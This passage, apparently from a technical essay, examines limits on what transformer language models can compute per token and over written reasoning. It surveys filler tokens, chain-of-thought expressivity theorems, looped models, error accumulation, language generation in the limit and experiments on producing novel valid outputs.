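The last row covers only 14 problems, so 7.1% is a single correct answer. But the drop at four steps is based on almost 300 problems, and the same model showed a similar decline on harder mathematics. On two tests that mostly require factual knowledge, written reasoning added at most 4.6 percentage points for any of the three models. We would expect this pattern if one pass is enough to recall a fact but too short for a long calculation. Kurtulush acknowledges that written reasoning adds both serial steps and total computation, so we can't tell from these scores which of the two helps.

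Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a task in which they could set the exact number of steps. They gave models a map with several equally long roads leading out from a central point, and named the place at the end of one road. The model had to name the first place on that road. The roads look alike from the centre, so the model had to trace the route link by link. They trained each model on maps of a single road length and corrected only its final answer.

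A small transformer learned to handle three steps in a single pass, and the much larger GPT-4o managed five. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off and worked examples in the prompt. These figures are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of roads. Models trained to write out the route solved maps with 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

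The number of layers does not fully explain this ceiling. Models trained only on five-step maps handled up to eight steps in the test, although direct training on six, seven or eight steps failed. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps in one pass because their training mixed easy maps with hard ones. A network can therefore carry out longer chains than it is likely to learn when training rewards only the final answer.

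Making models larger has not added many sequential steps to each pass. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that the serial depth available without written language closely follows the number of layers in open models, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on a similar measure and concludes that mixtures of experts probably have less serial depth than models that use all their parameters for every token. A model's parameter count, even if it is a trillion, is therefore a poor guide to how long a chain of reasoning fits into one pass.

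The limit appears even in questions that combine only two facts. To name the currency of the country where a singer was born, a model has to find the country and then its currency. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes two ways this can fail. Some models recall the connecting fact, here the country, but don't use it. In other cases, the network finds that fact too late, when few layers remain for the second step. Researchers fixed many of these late cases by copying the result from a late layer back into an earlier one and rerunning the layers in between. This suggests that the network had both facts but ran out of layers before it could combine them.

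It is hard to tell whether a model has combined two facts or has read the answer somewhere. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by using invented facts. It reports that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts without written steps, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, if a model learns in training that an invented person, Marta Quill, was born in Oslo, and then answers without written steps that she was born in Norway, it has produced a correct answer that its training data did not contain. The failure with two invented facts shows that this ability is fragile, but the success is hard to reconcile with the view that a single pass only looks up stored answers.

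### Extra tokens without extra steps

Researchers can give a model more computation without letting it write any reasoning, by inserting meaningless tokens such as dots, called filler or pause tokens, before the answer. The network runs all its layers at each dot, so 100 dots take about 100 times the computation of a single token.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of short digit sequences and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The sequences 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. A list of 12 sequences contains 220 possible triples. A small four-layer transformer failed on hard versions of the puzzle when it had to answer at once, even with five times as much training. With dots before the answer,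 it solved them perfectly.

The dots help because the work divides into independent parts. The network can add up one pair of sequences at each dot, then use a later layer to check whether a third sequence completes the triple. It combines the results at the final token. Twelve sequences form only 66 pairs, and the network can process them all in parallel.

Dots don't help with long chains of dependent steps. When a model writes a word of its own choice, the next pass can use that choice from the first layer. A dot can't pass on a result this way, because it is the same whatever the earlier passes computed. Later tokens can use what the network computed at the dots, but only in higher layers than the ones that computed it, so the longest chain can't exceed the number of layers. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with filler tokens stays within TC0 if the number of dots grows no faster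 than a fixed power of the input length. If following the five cups through a list of any length lies outside TC0, adding dots would therefore not let a model do it.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that pause tokens can let a transformer compute more within this limit. In the proof, the extra positions act as gates in a circuit, so adding them makes the circuit wider but not deeper. With enough pause tokens, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can compute everything in TC0. In the paper's experiments, a two-layer transformer with pause tokens learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, which it apparently could not learn without them.

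Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which earlier commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on common question-answering and mathematics problems with filler tokens such as dots than when they answered immediately. Their own transformer learned to use the dots only after training that showed it how to split the puzzle into independent parts. These results suggest that written reasoning helps partly because of what the tokens contain, not only because there are more of them.

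*Reading Between the Dots* reports that two newer large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do carry out hidden computation at filler tokens, in tasks such as retrieving facts and combining numbers. When the researchers swapped the values stored at these tokens between questions, the answers swapped too. Counting the words a model writes can therefore underestimate the computation it does before answering, although the limit on serial depth still applies.

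### Computed answers and stored answers

A network that can compute only some functions in one pass can still calculate answers it hasn't stored, as a pocket calculator does. Suppose that a model with 70 billion parameters can add any two eight-digit numbers in one pass. A table of the sums for all such pairs would take up about 100,000 times as much memory as the model's parameters, at 16 bits per parameter, so the model would have to calculate the sums. It would get them right even for pairs that had never occurred together in its training data.

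Experiments show that real models can do this on a modest scale. Kurtulush repeated the school mathematics test with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in the problems but keeps the calculations. If the models had memorised the original answers, their scores for immediate answers should have fallen sharply. The largest model fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, so memory may have helped a little, while one of the smaller models stayed at about 14%. The problems still followed familiar templates, so they tested the models on new numbers more than on new kinds of problem. Xu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, because their test maps were new and the fine-tuned models solved them almost perfectly up to the length they had learned.

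Memory matters most when a question needs more dependent steps than one pass allows, because a model that still answers correctly at once must have remembered the answer, found a shortcut or been lucky. For example, a model may be able to recite the factors of a famous 250-digit number because people have published them, but no known method would let it factor a new number of that size in a single pass. Limited computation therefore makes correct new answers rare when a model must answer hard questions immediately. This applies to LeCun's yes-or-no example, but not to a model that can write out its working.

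## What more steps add: written reasoning and repeated layers

A model's total computation grows with the length of its answer, but there are two arguments that the limit on computation per token still restricts what the model can compute over a whole answer. If these arguments were correct, a model could not produce a new result that takes a long calculation, however much it wrote.

### From one token to a whole answer

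The first argument, which appeared online in 2023, compares two unfinished sentences. One needs only the last word of "the United States of America". The other needs the result of applying SHA-1 500 times in a row, starting with the text "abc123". SHA-1 is a procedure that scrambles any text into a 160-bit number called a hash. The model does the same amount of computation for the next token in both cases. According to the argument, it therefore can't complete the second sentence, because a model that could would be able to solve every problem in constant time.

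This reasoning wrongly treats one calculation as a whole class of problems. Five hundred is a fixed number, so a network with enough layers could compute 500 applications of SHA-1 in one pass and still fail at 5,000. But the conclusion is plausible for real models that must answer immediately. Each application has 80 rounds, and each round uses the result of the one before. The full calculation therefore takes 40,000 sequential rounds with no known shortcut, which is far too many for an 80-layer network.

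Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue more generally in *Hallucination Stations* that a model cannot correctly carry out any task that needs more operations than the model performs. They estimate that a model of width d performs on the order of N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens. They support the claimed limit with the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 proof that computers can solve some problems only if they have enough time.

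The theorem is sound, but N² × d is only the computation needed to read the prompt. If the answer has T tokens, the total by the same estimate is about (N + T)² × d, which grows as the model writes. In one of the paper's own measurements, a Llama model with about 3.2 billion parameters always used 109 billion operations on a 17-token question. That is the total for processing 17 tokens at two operations per parameter for each token, so it covers reading the question but not writing a long answer.

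Their examples are also weaker than they look. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. But if the prompt contains both matrices, the number of tokens N is at least 2n², so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. Another example is listing every string of k tokens from a set of n. There are nᵏ such strings, but a model that lists them runs at least one forward pass for each.

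In an online forum discussion of the paper, a commenter called hwayne compared the model to a computer's processor, which does a bounded amount of work per clock cycle but can still sort a list by using more cycles.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, overcome the limit. They argue that a single step may be too hard, and that real token budgets are too small for many tasks. The first argument fails whenever the model can divide the hard step into easier ones. Token budgets are a real constraint, but tasks that take an exponential number of steps are impractical for ordinary computers too.

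### The hash, digit by digit

SHA-1 works on 32-bit words, which take eight hexadecimal digits each. It first expands the 16 words of its input to 80, which means calculating 64 new ones. Each of the 80 rounds then calculates one new word, and only moves or rotates the others. At the end, SHA-1 adds five words from the last rounds to five starting values, which gives the hash. A model that writes down every newly calculated word needs this much text:

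| What the model writes | Digits per application | Digits for 500 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 64 extra input words | 512 | 256,000 |
| One new word for each of 80 rounds | 640 | 320,000 |
| The finished hash | 40 | 20,000 |
| Total | 1,192 | 596,000 |

Each digit now needs only a short calculation, such as adding five numbers already in the text. At one digit per token, writing out the working takes about 600,000 tokens.

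By the earlier formula, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to write this text, whereas an ordinary program can compute the hash in fewer than a million. A model that can run code would do much better by writing a short program. But the final hash would be correct and probably absent from the training data, and the model would have reached it with the same limited computation for each token.

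### How much extra steps can compute

The hash example has a fixed length. For the general case, theorists ask which problems a transformer can solve as the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. Their main method is to make the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the method in their August 2026 survey:

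1. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved.
2. To find the machine's present position, attention adds up all the moves so far.
3. Attention then finds the last time the machine was at that position and reads the symbol it left there.
4. The transformer looks up the machine's rule for this state and symbol, and writes the next token.

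Each of these operations takes a fixed number of layers. The tape needs no separate memory, because the written tokens contain its whole history.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, used such a construction to prove that t written steps are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine. Together with later results in the survey, their theorems give the following picture:

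| Written steps for an input of n symbols | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing beyond TC0 |
| About n | Every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that a computer can calculate |

The result in the first row holds because a logarithmic number of steps allows few chains. For an input of 1,000 symbols, the base-2 logarithm is about ten. If the model chooses between two tokens at each of ten steps, there are just 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit can examine all of them in parallel.

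The five-cup task belongs in the second row. The model writes the cups' current order after each instruction, so it can work out the next order from just the current one and the next instruction. If the vocabulary has a token for each of the 120 orders, a list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 tokens. Each token then needs only a small calculation, although the whole task probably doesn't fit into one pass of any fixed network.

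These results depend on idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the network's numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Their constructions also use attention that gives equal weight to the highest-scoring tokens and none to the rest, a rule that no token may attend to itself, and slightly more flexible normalisation than usual. The upper limits on what the model can solve don't depend on the last three assumptions.

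In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar theorem for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits. With T written steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. It writes the value of one gate at a time, using attention to look up that gate's inputs. The theorem allows a different transformer for each input length, with a width that grows with the logarithm of the length.

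Li and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks that seem to need many dependent steps, such as composing permutations, as in the cups puzzle, and squaring a number repeatedly, which resembles hashing a hash over and over. Without written steps, the networks needed many layers or failed completely. With written steps, they succeeded once they had a few layers.

Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program replaced the usual softmax attention with a simpler kind that ignores all but the highest-scoring tokens. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves this for softmax attention by having the transformer imitate a machine that keeps counters instead of a tape. For arbitrary input text, the construction also needs information about the distance between tokens.

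A transformer imitating another machine can take exponentially more steps than that machine, according to Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. Their own construction needs only a number of tokens proportional to the machine's running time, but its depth and width must grow with the logarithm of that time. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The theorems are therefore closer to real models than the early assumptions suggested.

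Other theorems set a minimum length for the written reasoning. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that the reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the input's length for parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They found similar limits for multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a network connects two points. Their proofs assume that each attention head looks at exactly one token. This makes the model weaker than a real transformer, so the limits don't contradict the finding that multiplication is in TC0.

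In experiments with up to 500 bits, transformers still computed parity when they wrote only every third intermediate result, but failed with larger gaps. A model can therefore skip some steps, but a calculation that can be described briefly may still need many tokens.

### Repeating the layers

Each token of written reasoning carries at most about 16 bits if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The last layer's hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates a score for each possible next token, can carry far more. Several designs therefore run extra computation on hidden states before the model chooses a token.

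A looped transformer sends the output of its layers back to the first layer and runs them again. Recurrent-depth models do the same with a block of layers inside the network. Another design, Coconut, feeds the last hidden state into the model in place of the next token. A hidden state, unlike a filler dot, can carry an earlier result back to the first layer, so each repetition adds serial depth.

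Energy-based transformers refine a guess instead. The network gives each candidate prediction an energy, a number that is low when the prediction fits the text. The model starts with a rough prediction y and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the energy:

new y = y − α × (slope of the energy at y)

Suppose y is a single number, its energy is (y − 3)², and the step size α is 0.25. Starting from 7, the prediction moves to 5, then 4, then 3.5, and continues towards 3. In a language model, y stands for the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and each step requires another run of the network.

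These designs can vary the amount of computation per token. If the developers fix the number of repetitions, every token still gets the same amount, though more than it would without repetition. But a looped model can stop when its hidden state has almost stopped changing, and an energy-based model can stop when the energy no longer falls. Such a model might use two repetitions for an easy word and fifty for a hard one.

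*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares written steps with loops. It represents a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which depend on others. A model that writes does these calculations one at a time, so the number of steps grows with the size of the network. A looped model can do all the calculations at the same level at once, so the number of loops grows only with the network's depth. For example, combining 64 rearrangements of cups takes 63 small calculations, but only six rounds if the model combines them in pairs.

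Their experiments follow this pattern. The models in the table had to solve problems with 16 to 64 elements:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining rearrangements | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Finding whether two points are connected | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.4% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.6% | 82.5% |
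| Counting the edits between two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 80.9% | 94.8% |

On the first task, 0.8% is the accuracy expected from guessing among 120 possibilities. The looped model reached 100% with six loops, the number of rounds that combining in pairs requires, while the model that wrote out its reasoning needed 32 steps.

A loop takes more arithmetic than a written step, because it processes every position in the text again. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is similar, since hardware can process the positions in parallel. Their models learned one artificial task each, so we can't infer from their scores how a large looped language model would perform on ordinary questions.

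Depth has a similar advantage for following a chain of links through a text. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of links, so doubling the length of the chain takes only a fixed number of extra layers. Shallow transformers with written reasoning can't do this task efficiently.

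Written reasoning has its own advantage because the model draws each token at random. It can estimate how many solutions a problem has by testing random candidates, much as a pollster estimates an election result from a sample. Repeated layers always give the same hidden state for the same input. Xu and Sato prove that, if a common but unproven assumption about randomised algorithms holds, this difference makes written reasoning better suited to some counting and sampling problems. When they asked for random valid colourings of a graph, the model with repeated layers mostly produced colourings from a small group, while the model that wrote out its steps covered the possibilities more evenly. A model needs this variety to find unfamiliar solutions.

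### Learning the steps

Even if a theorem shows that some transformer can carry out a procedure, training may not find that transformer. The standard example is parity, which is in TC0. A suitable transformer could compute it in one pass, but in practice it is hard to train transformers to do so for long inputs. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a network that ignores one bit does no better than guessing. Amiri and colleagues cite work showing that transformers can represent such functions only with very finely balanced parameters, which training rarely finds.

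Written steps make the task much easier to learn. The model reads one bit at a time and writes whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, so each step depends on only two bits. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyses a one-layer transformer that has to find the parity of a hidden subset of the bits. The model needs many updates if it is trained only on the final answer, but a single update is enough if it is also given the correct intermediate results during training. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a favourable learning guarantee for the parity of the whole input when the model writes its steps, and a much worse one when it doesn't.

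Kim and Suzuki's fastest result depends on someone supplying the right steps. Textbooks contain such steps for long division and many proofs. An unsolved problem has no worked solution to copy, so a model has to assemble one from steps it learned elsewhere. The expressivity theorems show that a suitable sequence can exist within the model's limits, but not how likely the model is to write it.

### Running out of room

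Every real model has a context window, a maximum length of text that it can read at once. A long calculation eventually fills the window unless the model has a way to discard old working. The hash calculation would take up more than half of a one-million-token window, a size that Sikka and Sikka report for some models.

But most of that text is useless after a while. Once the model has finished one hash, it can delete its working and start the next application with only the 40-digit result and a count of the applications remaining. Brösamle and Eckstein analyse this approach, which they call summarised chain of thought. The model writes a section, summarises what it still needs, and continues from the summary alone. They prove that the context then needs to grow only with the memory the calculation uses, not with its running time.

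They tested the idea on Sudoku by training small transformers to imitate a search procedure that guesses a digit, follows the consequences and goes back if the guess fails. Models that kept all their working failed beyond a certain length, while models of the same size that wrote summaries solved very hard puzzles reliably. For the models without summaries, more precise numbers made almost no difference, but a larger network helped.

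Summaries don't help with tasks that need a huge memory or an astronomical number of steps. Any physical computer has the same limits, because its memory and time are finite.

### Whether errors must accumulate

LeCun has a further objection to long answers. Suppose that every token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then:

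P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance. If the assumptions hold, longer written reasoning is less likely to be correct, because each extra step of computation adds another chance to fail.

Errors accumulate to some extent. In Kurtulush's tests on school mathematics, the largest model's accuracy with written reasoning fell slightly as problems grew from one calculation to six, about as much as a 2% error rate per calculation would cause. But one calculation usually takes many tokens, so the error rate per token must have been much lower. Many word choices are unlikely to cause an error, because a solution can be worded differently and still be right.

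The assumption that the model can never recover matters more. A model that writes "this can't be right, because the total must be even" can go back and correct the mistake. Suppose that a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that the model notices and repairs a wrong one with probability r. In the long run, the chance of being on the right track is then:

P(correct) = r / (r + e)

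With e at 1% and r at 20%, this is about 95%, whether the reasoning takes a thousand steps or a million. LeCun's formula is the special case where r is zero.

The Sudoku models show that a transformer can learn to abandon a line of reasoning, because the procedure they imitate constantly makes wrong guesses and undoes them. Their success on very hard puzzles is also evidence against the claim that long written reasoning inevitably goes wrong. But guessing is a planned part of the search, so undoing a wrong guess is easier than noticing an unexpected mistake.

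In the hash calculation, a single wrong digit makes everything after it wrong. If the model gets one digit in 10,000 wrong and never checks its work, its chance of finishing correctly is roughly 1 in 10²⁶. Its chance is much better if it calculates each of the 500 hashes twice and repeats both runs whenever the results disagree. One run of 1,192 digits is correct about 89% of the time, and both runs are correct about 79% of the time. Two random mistakes will almost never produce the same wrong hash. The model would therefore need about 1.5 million tokens in total and would very probably finish with the right answer.

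This works only if the mistakes are independent. If the model has learned one of SHA-1's constants incorrectly, both runs will produce the same wrong hash, and only a check outside the model's own calculation will reveal the error.

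## Whether learning from examples yields valid outputs that were not among them

According to the argument from data, if a model learns only from examples, anything it writes that isn't one of them should be right only by luck, however much the model can compute. To test this, theorists have studied what any learner could do with a finite set of examples, and experimenters have trained models on small invented worlds where every right answer is known.

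### A game with an unknown language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets the problem up as a game. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list, which can be infinite as long as its entries can be numbered. In each round, the adversary reveals one string from that language. It can reveal the strings in any order, but every string must eventually appear. The generator must then output an unrevealed string from the same language.

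The generator can check whether a string belongs to any numbered language on the list, but it can't directly check strings against the secret one, and it gets no feedback on whether its outputs are right. It wins if, after some round, every output is both valid and new.

In an older version of the game, the learner must name the secret language. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can always do this, even for quite simple lists, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which lists allow it. By contrast, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every list.

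One of their examples shows why generation is easier. Suppose each language is a sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers that either goes up from some starting number or extends endlessly in both directions. The adversary reveals 7 and 19. The step between numbers must divide 12, so the sequence must also contain 31, 43, 55 and so on. The generator can output these forever, skipping any the adversary has revealed, without knowing which divisor of 12 the step is.

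If a learner has to name the sequence, an adversary can stop it from ever settling on the right answer. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "all whole numbers from 0 upwards". It then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then does the same with −2, and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the guess the adversary is waiting for, the adversary keeps counting upwards and the learner never names the right sequence. If the learner always makes that guess, the adversary eventually reveals every whole number, positive and negative, so the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

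### How the generator wins

Using the first language on the list that fits all the examples can fail if a larger language that contains the secret one comes before it. If the secret language is the even numbers and the list begins with all positive whole numbers, no example will rule out the first entry, and the generator may keep producing odd numbers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method prefers smaller languages. They call a language critical if it fits all the examples so far and lies entirely inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. In round t, the generator does the following:

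1. It takes the first t languages on the list and discards any that lack a revealed string.
2. It finds the critical languages among the rest. Each of these lies inside the one before.
3. It outputs a new string from the last critical language.

Suppose that the list contains, in this order, all positive whole numbers, the multiples of three, the even numbers and the multiples of four. The secret language is the even numbers. If the generator always picks the smallest number that neither player has used, the game could begin like this:

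| Round | Revealed | Language the generator uses | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | All positive whole numbers | 1 | No |
| 2 | 24 | Multiples of three | 3 | No |
| 3 | 8 | Even numbers | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 16 | Multiples of four | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | Even numbers | 6 | Yes |

In round 4 the generator uses the wrong language, but its output is still valid because every multiple of four is even.

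The proof that this always works is short. Any language that comes before the secret one on the list and doesn't contain all of it lacks some string of the secret language. The adversary must eventually reveal that string, which rules the language out. Only finitely many languages come before the secret one, so after some round the secret language is always critical. Every critical language further down the list is contained in it, so the generator can safely use the last critical language, even though it never identifies the secret one.

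The generator can win even when the examples never guarantee that any particular new string is valid. Suppose each language is now an upward sequence plus any finite set of exceptions. The numbers the adversary has revealed so far might all be exceptions, so no other number is certain to belong. The generator can still win by taking the two largest numbers revealed and continuing with the same step. If the secret language is the multiples of 5 plus the exceptions 52 and 1,002, this rule may at first output 1,952, which is wrong. But eventually the two largest revealed numbers will both be multiples of 5, and every output from then on will be valid and new.

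### Validity against breadth

A generator can win this game with little variety in its output. In the example, it could output only multiples of four for ever. With a longer list, it might move on to multiples of 8, 16 and 32, covering an ever sparser part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early mistakes to hallucination and the later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output.

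Kleinberg and Wei measured this breadth in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025). They put the strings of the secret language in a fixed order, consider the share of the first N that the generator ever outputs, and ask how low this share can fall as N grows. For example, a generator that outputs every multiple of 8 but no other even number covers a quarter of the even numbers. The original algorithm sometimes covers a share that shrinks to zero. Kleinberg and Wei's earlier algorithm always covers at least one eighth, and this paper raises the guarantee to one half, the best possible.

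The limit of one half comes from the rules of the game. If the adversary always reveals the first unused string in the order, it takes at least half of the first N strings before the generator can output them. This would happen even if the generator knew the language from the start, so the limit does not measure how well a generator can learn.

Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, express the same limit as recall, the share of the language that the generator eventually produces. They credit the bound to Kleinberg and Wei, and show that the generator can reach a recall of one if some fixed share of its outputs, however small, may repeat revealed strings, and if it may keep producing invalid strings as long as their share of the output tends to zero.

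The generator makes a safe choice in most rounds but occasionally guesses, outputting the next entry in a list of all possible strings. If it guesses in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, only 19 of the first million outputs are guesses, yet every valid string eventually appears. Full recall in this sense is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes partly from trying every possible string over unlimited time.

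Another of Kleinberg and Wei's results is closer to a language model's situation, since training data never contains every valid sentence. They let the adversary hide part of the language permanently, as long as it reveals infinitely many strings. The generator can still win for every list. If the adversary reveals 10% of the language, the best guarantee is that the generator covers 5% of the language. According to Strauss and colleagues, this guarantee rises to 90%, without any repeats, if the generator is allowed to make mistakes that become ever rarer, because it can eventually find the strings that the adversary never reveals.

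### What the theorems leave out

These results show that a system can learn only from examples and still produce valid outputs that were not among them. They don't show that a trained transformer is a good generator in this sense. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm goes through an explicit list of languages that is sure to contain the right one, and it can check whether any given string belongs to each one. A neural network has no such list. Training adjusts its parameters to predict text that may contain errors, whereas the adversary in the game reveals only valid strings.

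For an infinite list of candidate languages, the theorems also don't limit how long a generator can keep making mistakes. The round after which all outputs are valid may depend on both the secret language and the order of the examples, as *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes. A generator that makes a trillion mistakes first still counts as successful. For a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a fixed number of different examples is enough, but that number could also be far too large for practical use.

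Kleinberg and Mullainathan name the worst-case approach as their main limitation because it ignores the statistical regularities that real models learn from. Those regularities may make the task easier than it is in the game. The game also treats all new strings as equally good, so continuing a sequence of even numbers counts as much as producing a valuable theorem.

### Experiments with a known set of right answers

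In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested real networks on four tasks they built so that they could check every output against both the rules and the full training data. They based two of the tasks on Boden's combinational creativity and two on her exploratory creativity.

The simplest task is sibling discovery, which uses five invented parents with 500 children each. Every training example names two siblings and then their parent, and the model has to write new examples of the same kind. The task imitates puns such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", in which the word that connects two unrelated things comes last. The model never sees the family tree, so it must work out from the examples which children belong to which parent. About 1.25 million different examples are possible, counting each order of two siblings separately, so the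 50,000 training examples cover at most about 4% of them.

Triangle discovery uses a network of 999 points. The training data lists many single links between points and some triangles, which are sets of three points that all link to one another. The model has to write a triangle that was not among the training examples, and all three links must exist in the network, which it learned only from training. In the two other tasks, the model writes a shuffled list of links that join nine points into a circle or a line. The same arrangement with different names for the points doesn't count as new.

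The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another:

score = number of different, valid, unseen outputs ÷ number of all outputs

In one of the paper's illustrations, a model writes eight sibling examples. Three are invalid, two copy the training data and one repeats an earlier output, so only two of the eight count and the score is 25%.

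The researchers compared ordinary next-token training with "teacherless" training and with diffusion models. In teacherless training, which they mixed with the ordinary kind, the model must predict all the tokens of an example without seeing the earlier ones. Diffusion models start with a fully masked text and fill it in over many steps. On the two discovery tasks, Gemma, a Google model with two billion parameters, scored nearly five times as high with teacherless training as with ordinary training. A small diffusion model scored up to five times as high as a next-token transformer of similar size. Transformers that small improved little or not at all with teacherless training.

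The next-token models scored lower, but above zero. They produced valid combinations that were absent from their training data, which contradicts the claim that a next-token predictor can never do so. Nagarajan and colleagues describe next-token learning on these tasks as "mediocre" and distinguish it from cases in which it fails completely. In almost all settings, the models lost most of their points by copying training examples. In one experiment on sibling discovery, a next-token model's score rose for the first 10,000 training steps and then fell because longer training made the model copy more, although its valid outputs remained varied.

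### Why next-token training did worse

Nagarajan and colleagues propose an explanation based on the order of the words. The easiest way to write a sibling example is to choose a parent, then pick two of its children, which requires knowing only 2,500 links between parents and children. But in next-token training, the model sees both children before it has to predict the parent, so it can look up the parent they share. It therefore gets little practice at choosing a parent in advance. To predict the second child from the first, it has to learn which children go together, and there are 500 times as many of these combinations as there are parent-child links.

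The researchers tested this by putting the parent first in the training examples. The next-token model's score improved, as they had predicted, but stayed well below that of the teacherless model trained on the original order. They expect the gap to narrow with enough training data, because next-token training can learn the task but needs more examples to do so.

The teacherless transformers generated their answers one token at a time, as the ordinary ones did, so their higher scores must come from a difference in training. LeCun's objections to language models concern how they generate text, but this experiment does not support the idea that generating text token by token prevents a model from producing new and valid outputs.

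### Adding randomness at the start

Language models normally get their variety from sampling each output token. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried adding randomness at the input, a method they call seed-conditioning. They put a meaningless string, usually ten random capital letters, before each training example and gave the model a new random string each time it generated text. The model then produced varied outputs even at temperature zero. Longer strings raised the scores further.

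The random letters had a large effect on Gemma's score. Without them, it scored almost nothing at ordinary temperature settings because it kept producing the same output. The next-token scores above therefore depend partly on this method. Pause tokens, which give the network extra computation but no randomness, did not help Gemma. This suggests that it had trouble making varied choices, not that it lacked computation before the answer.

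The researchers don't know why arbitrary letters work so well. One explanation they suggest is that a random start lets the network develop a single idea, whereas sampling at the output requires it to process many ideas at once until a token is selected. The method did not improve their diffusion model, and it made no difference to the variety of news summaries, where the article leaves less room for choice. The method also requires special training, unlike a change of temperature.

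Aditi Raghunathan, a co-author, discussed the subject in *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, a 2026 lecture at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The lecture's abstract states the result more strongly than the paper does, saying that next-token learning "fails to plan" in these tasks. It also says that language models tend to repeat the same errors across many attempts at mathematics problems. A short prefix that steers the model towards different lines of reasoning reportedly made these attempts four times as efficient.

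In all four tasks, the model must produce new examples of a kind it has already seen. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a far simpler form of novelty than real creative work requires, and they make no claim about models that write out their reasoning. For such models, we need tests on problems that differ in kind from the training examples.

### Reasoning on unfamiliar problems

In 2025, Zhao, Tan and colleagues ran such a test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained small transformers from scratch to transform short strings of letters and write down each intermediate result. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another rotates the string. For example, "CLAY" becomes "PYNL" and then "LPYN".

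The models did almost perfectly on problems like those in their training data. Their accuracy collapsed when problems combined the operations in unfamiliar ways or had an unfamiliar length, and it also fell when the prompt format changed. The models could write fluent steps that led to a wrong answer. A little extra training on the new kind of problem restored much of the accuracy. Zhao, Tan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models extend their range of familiar patterns without learning to reason in general.

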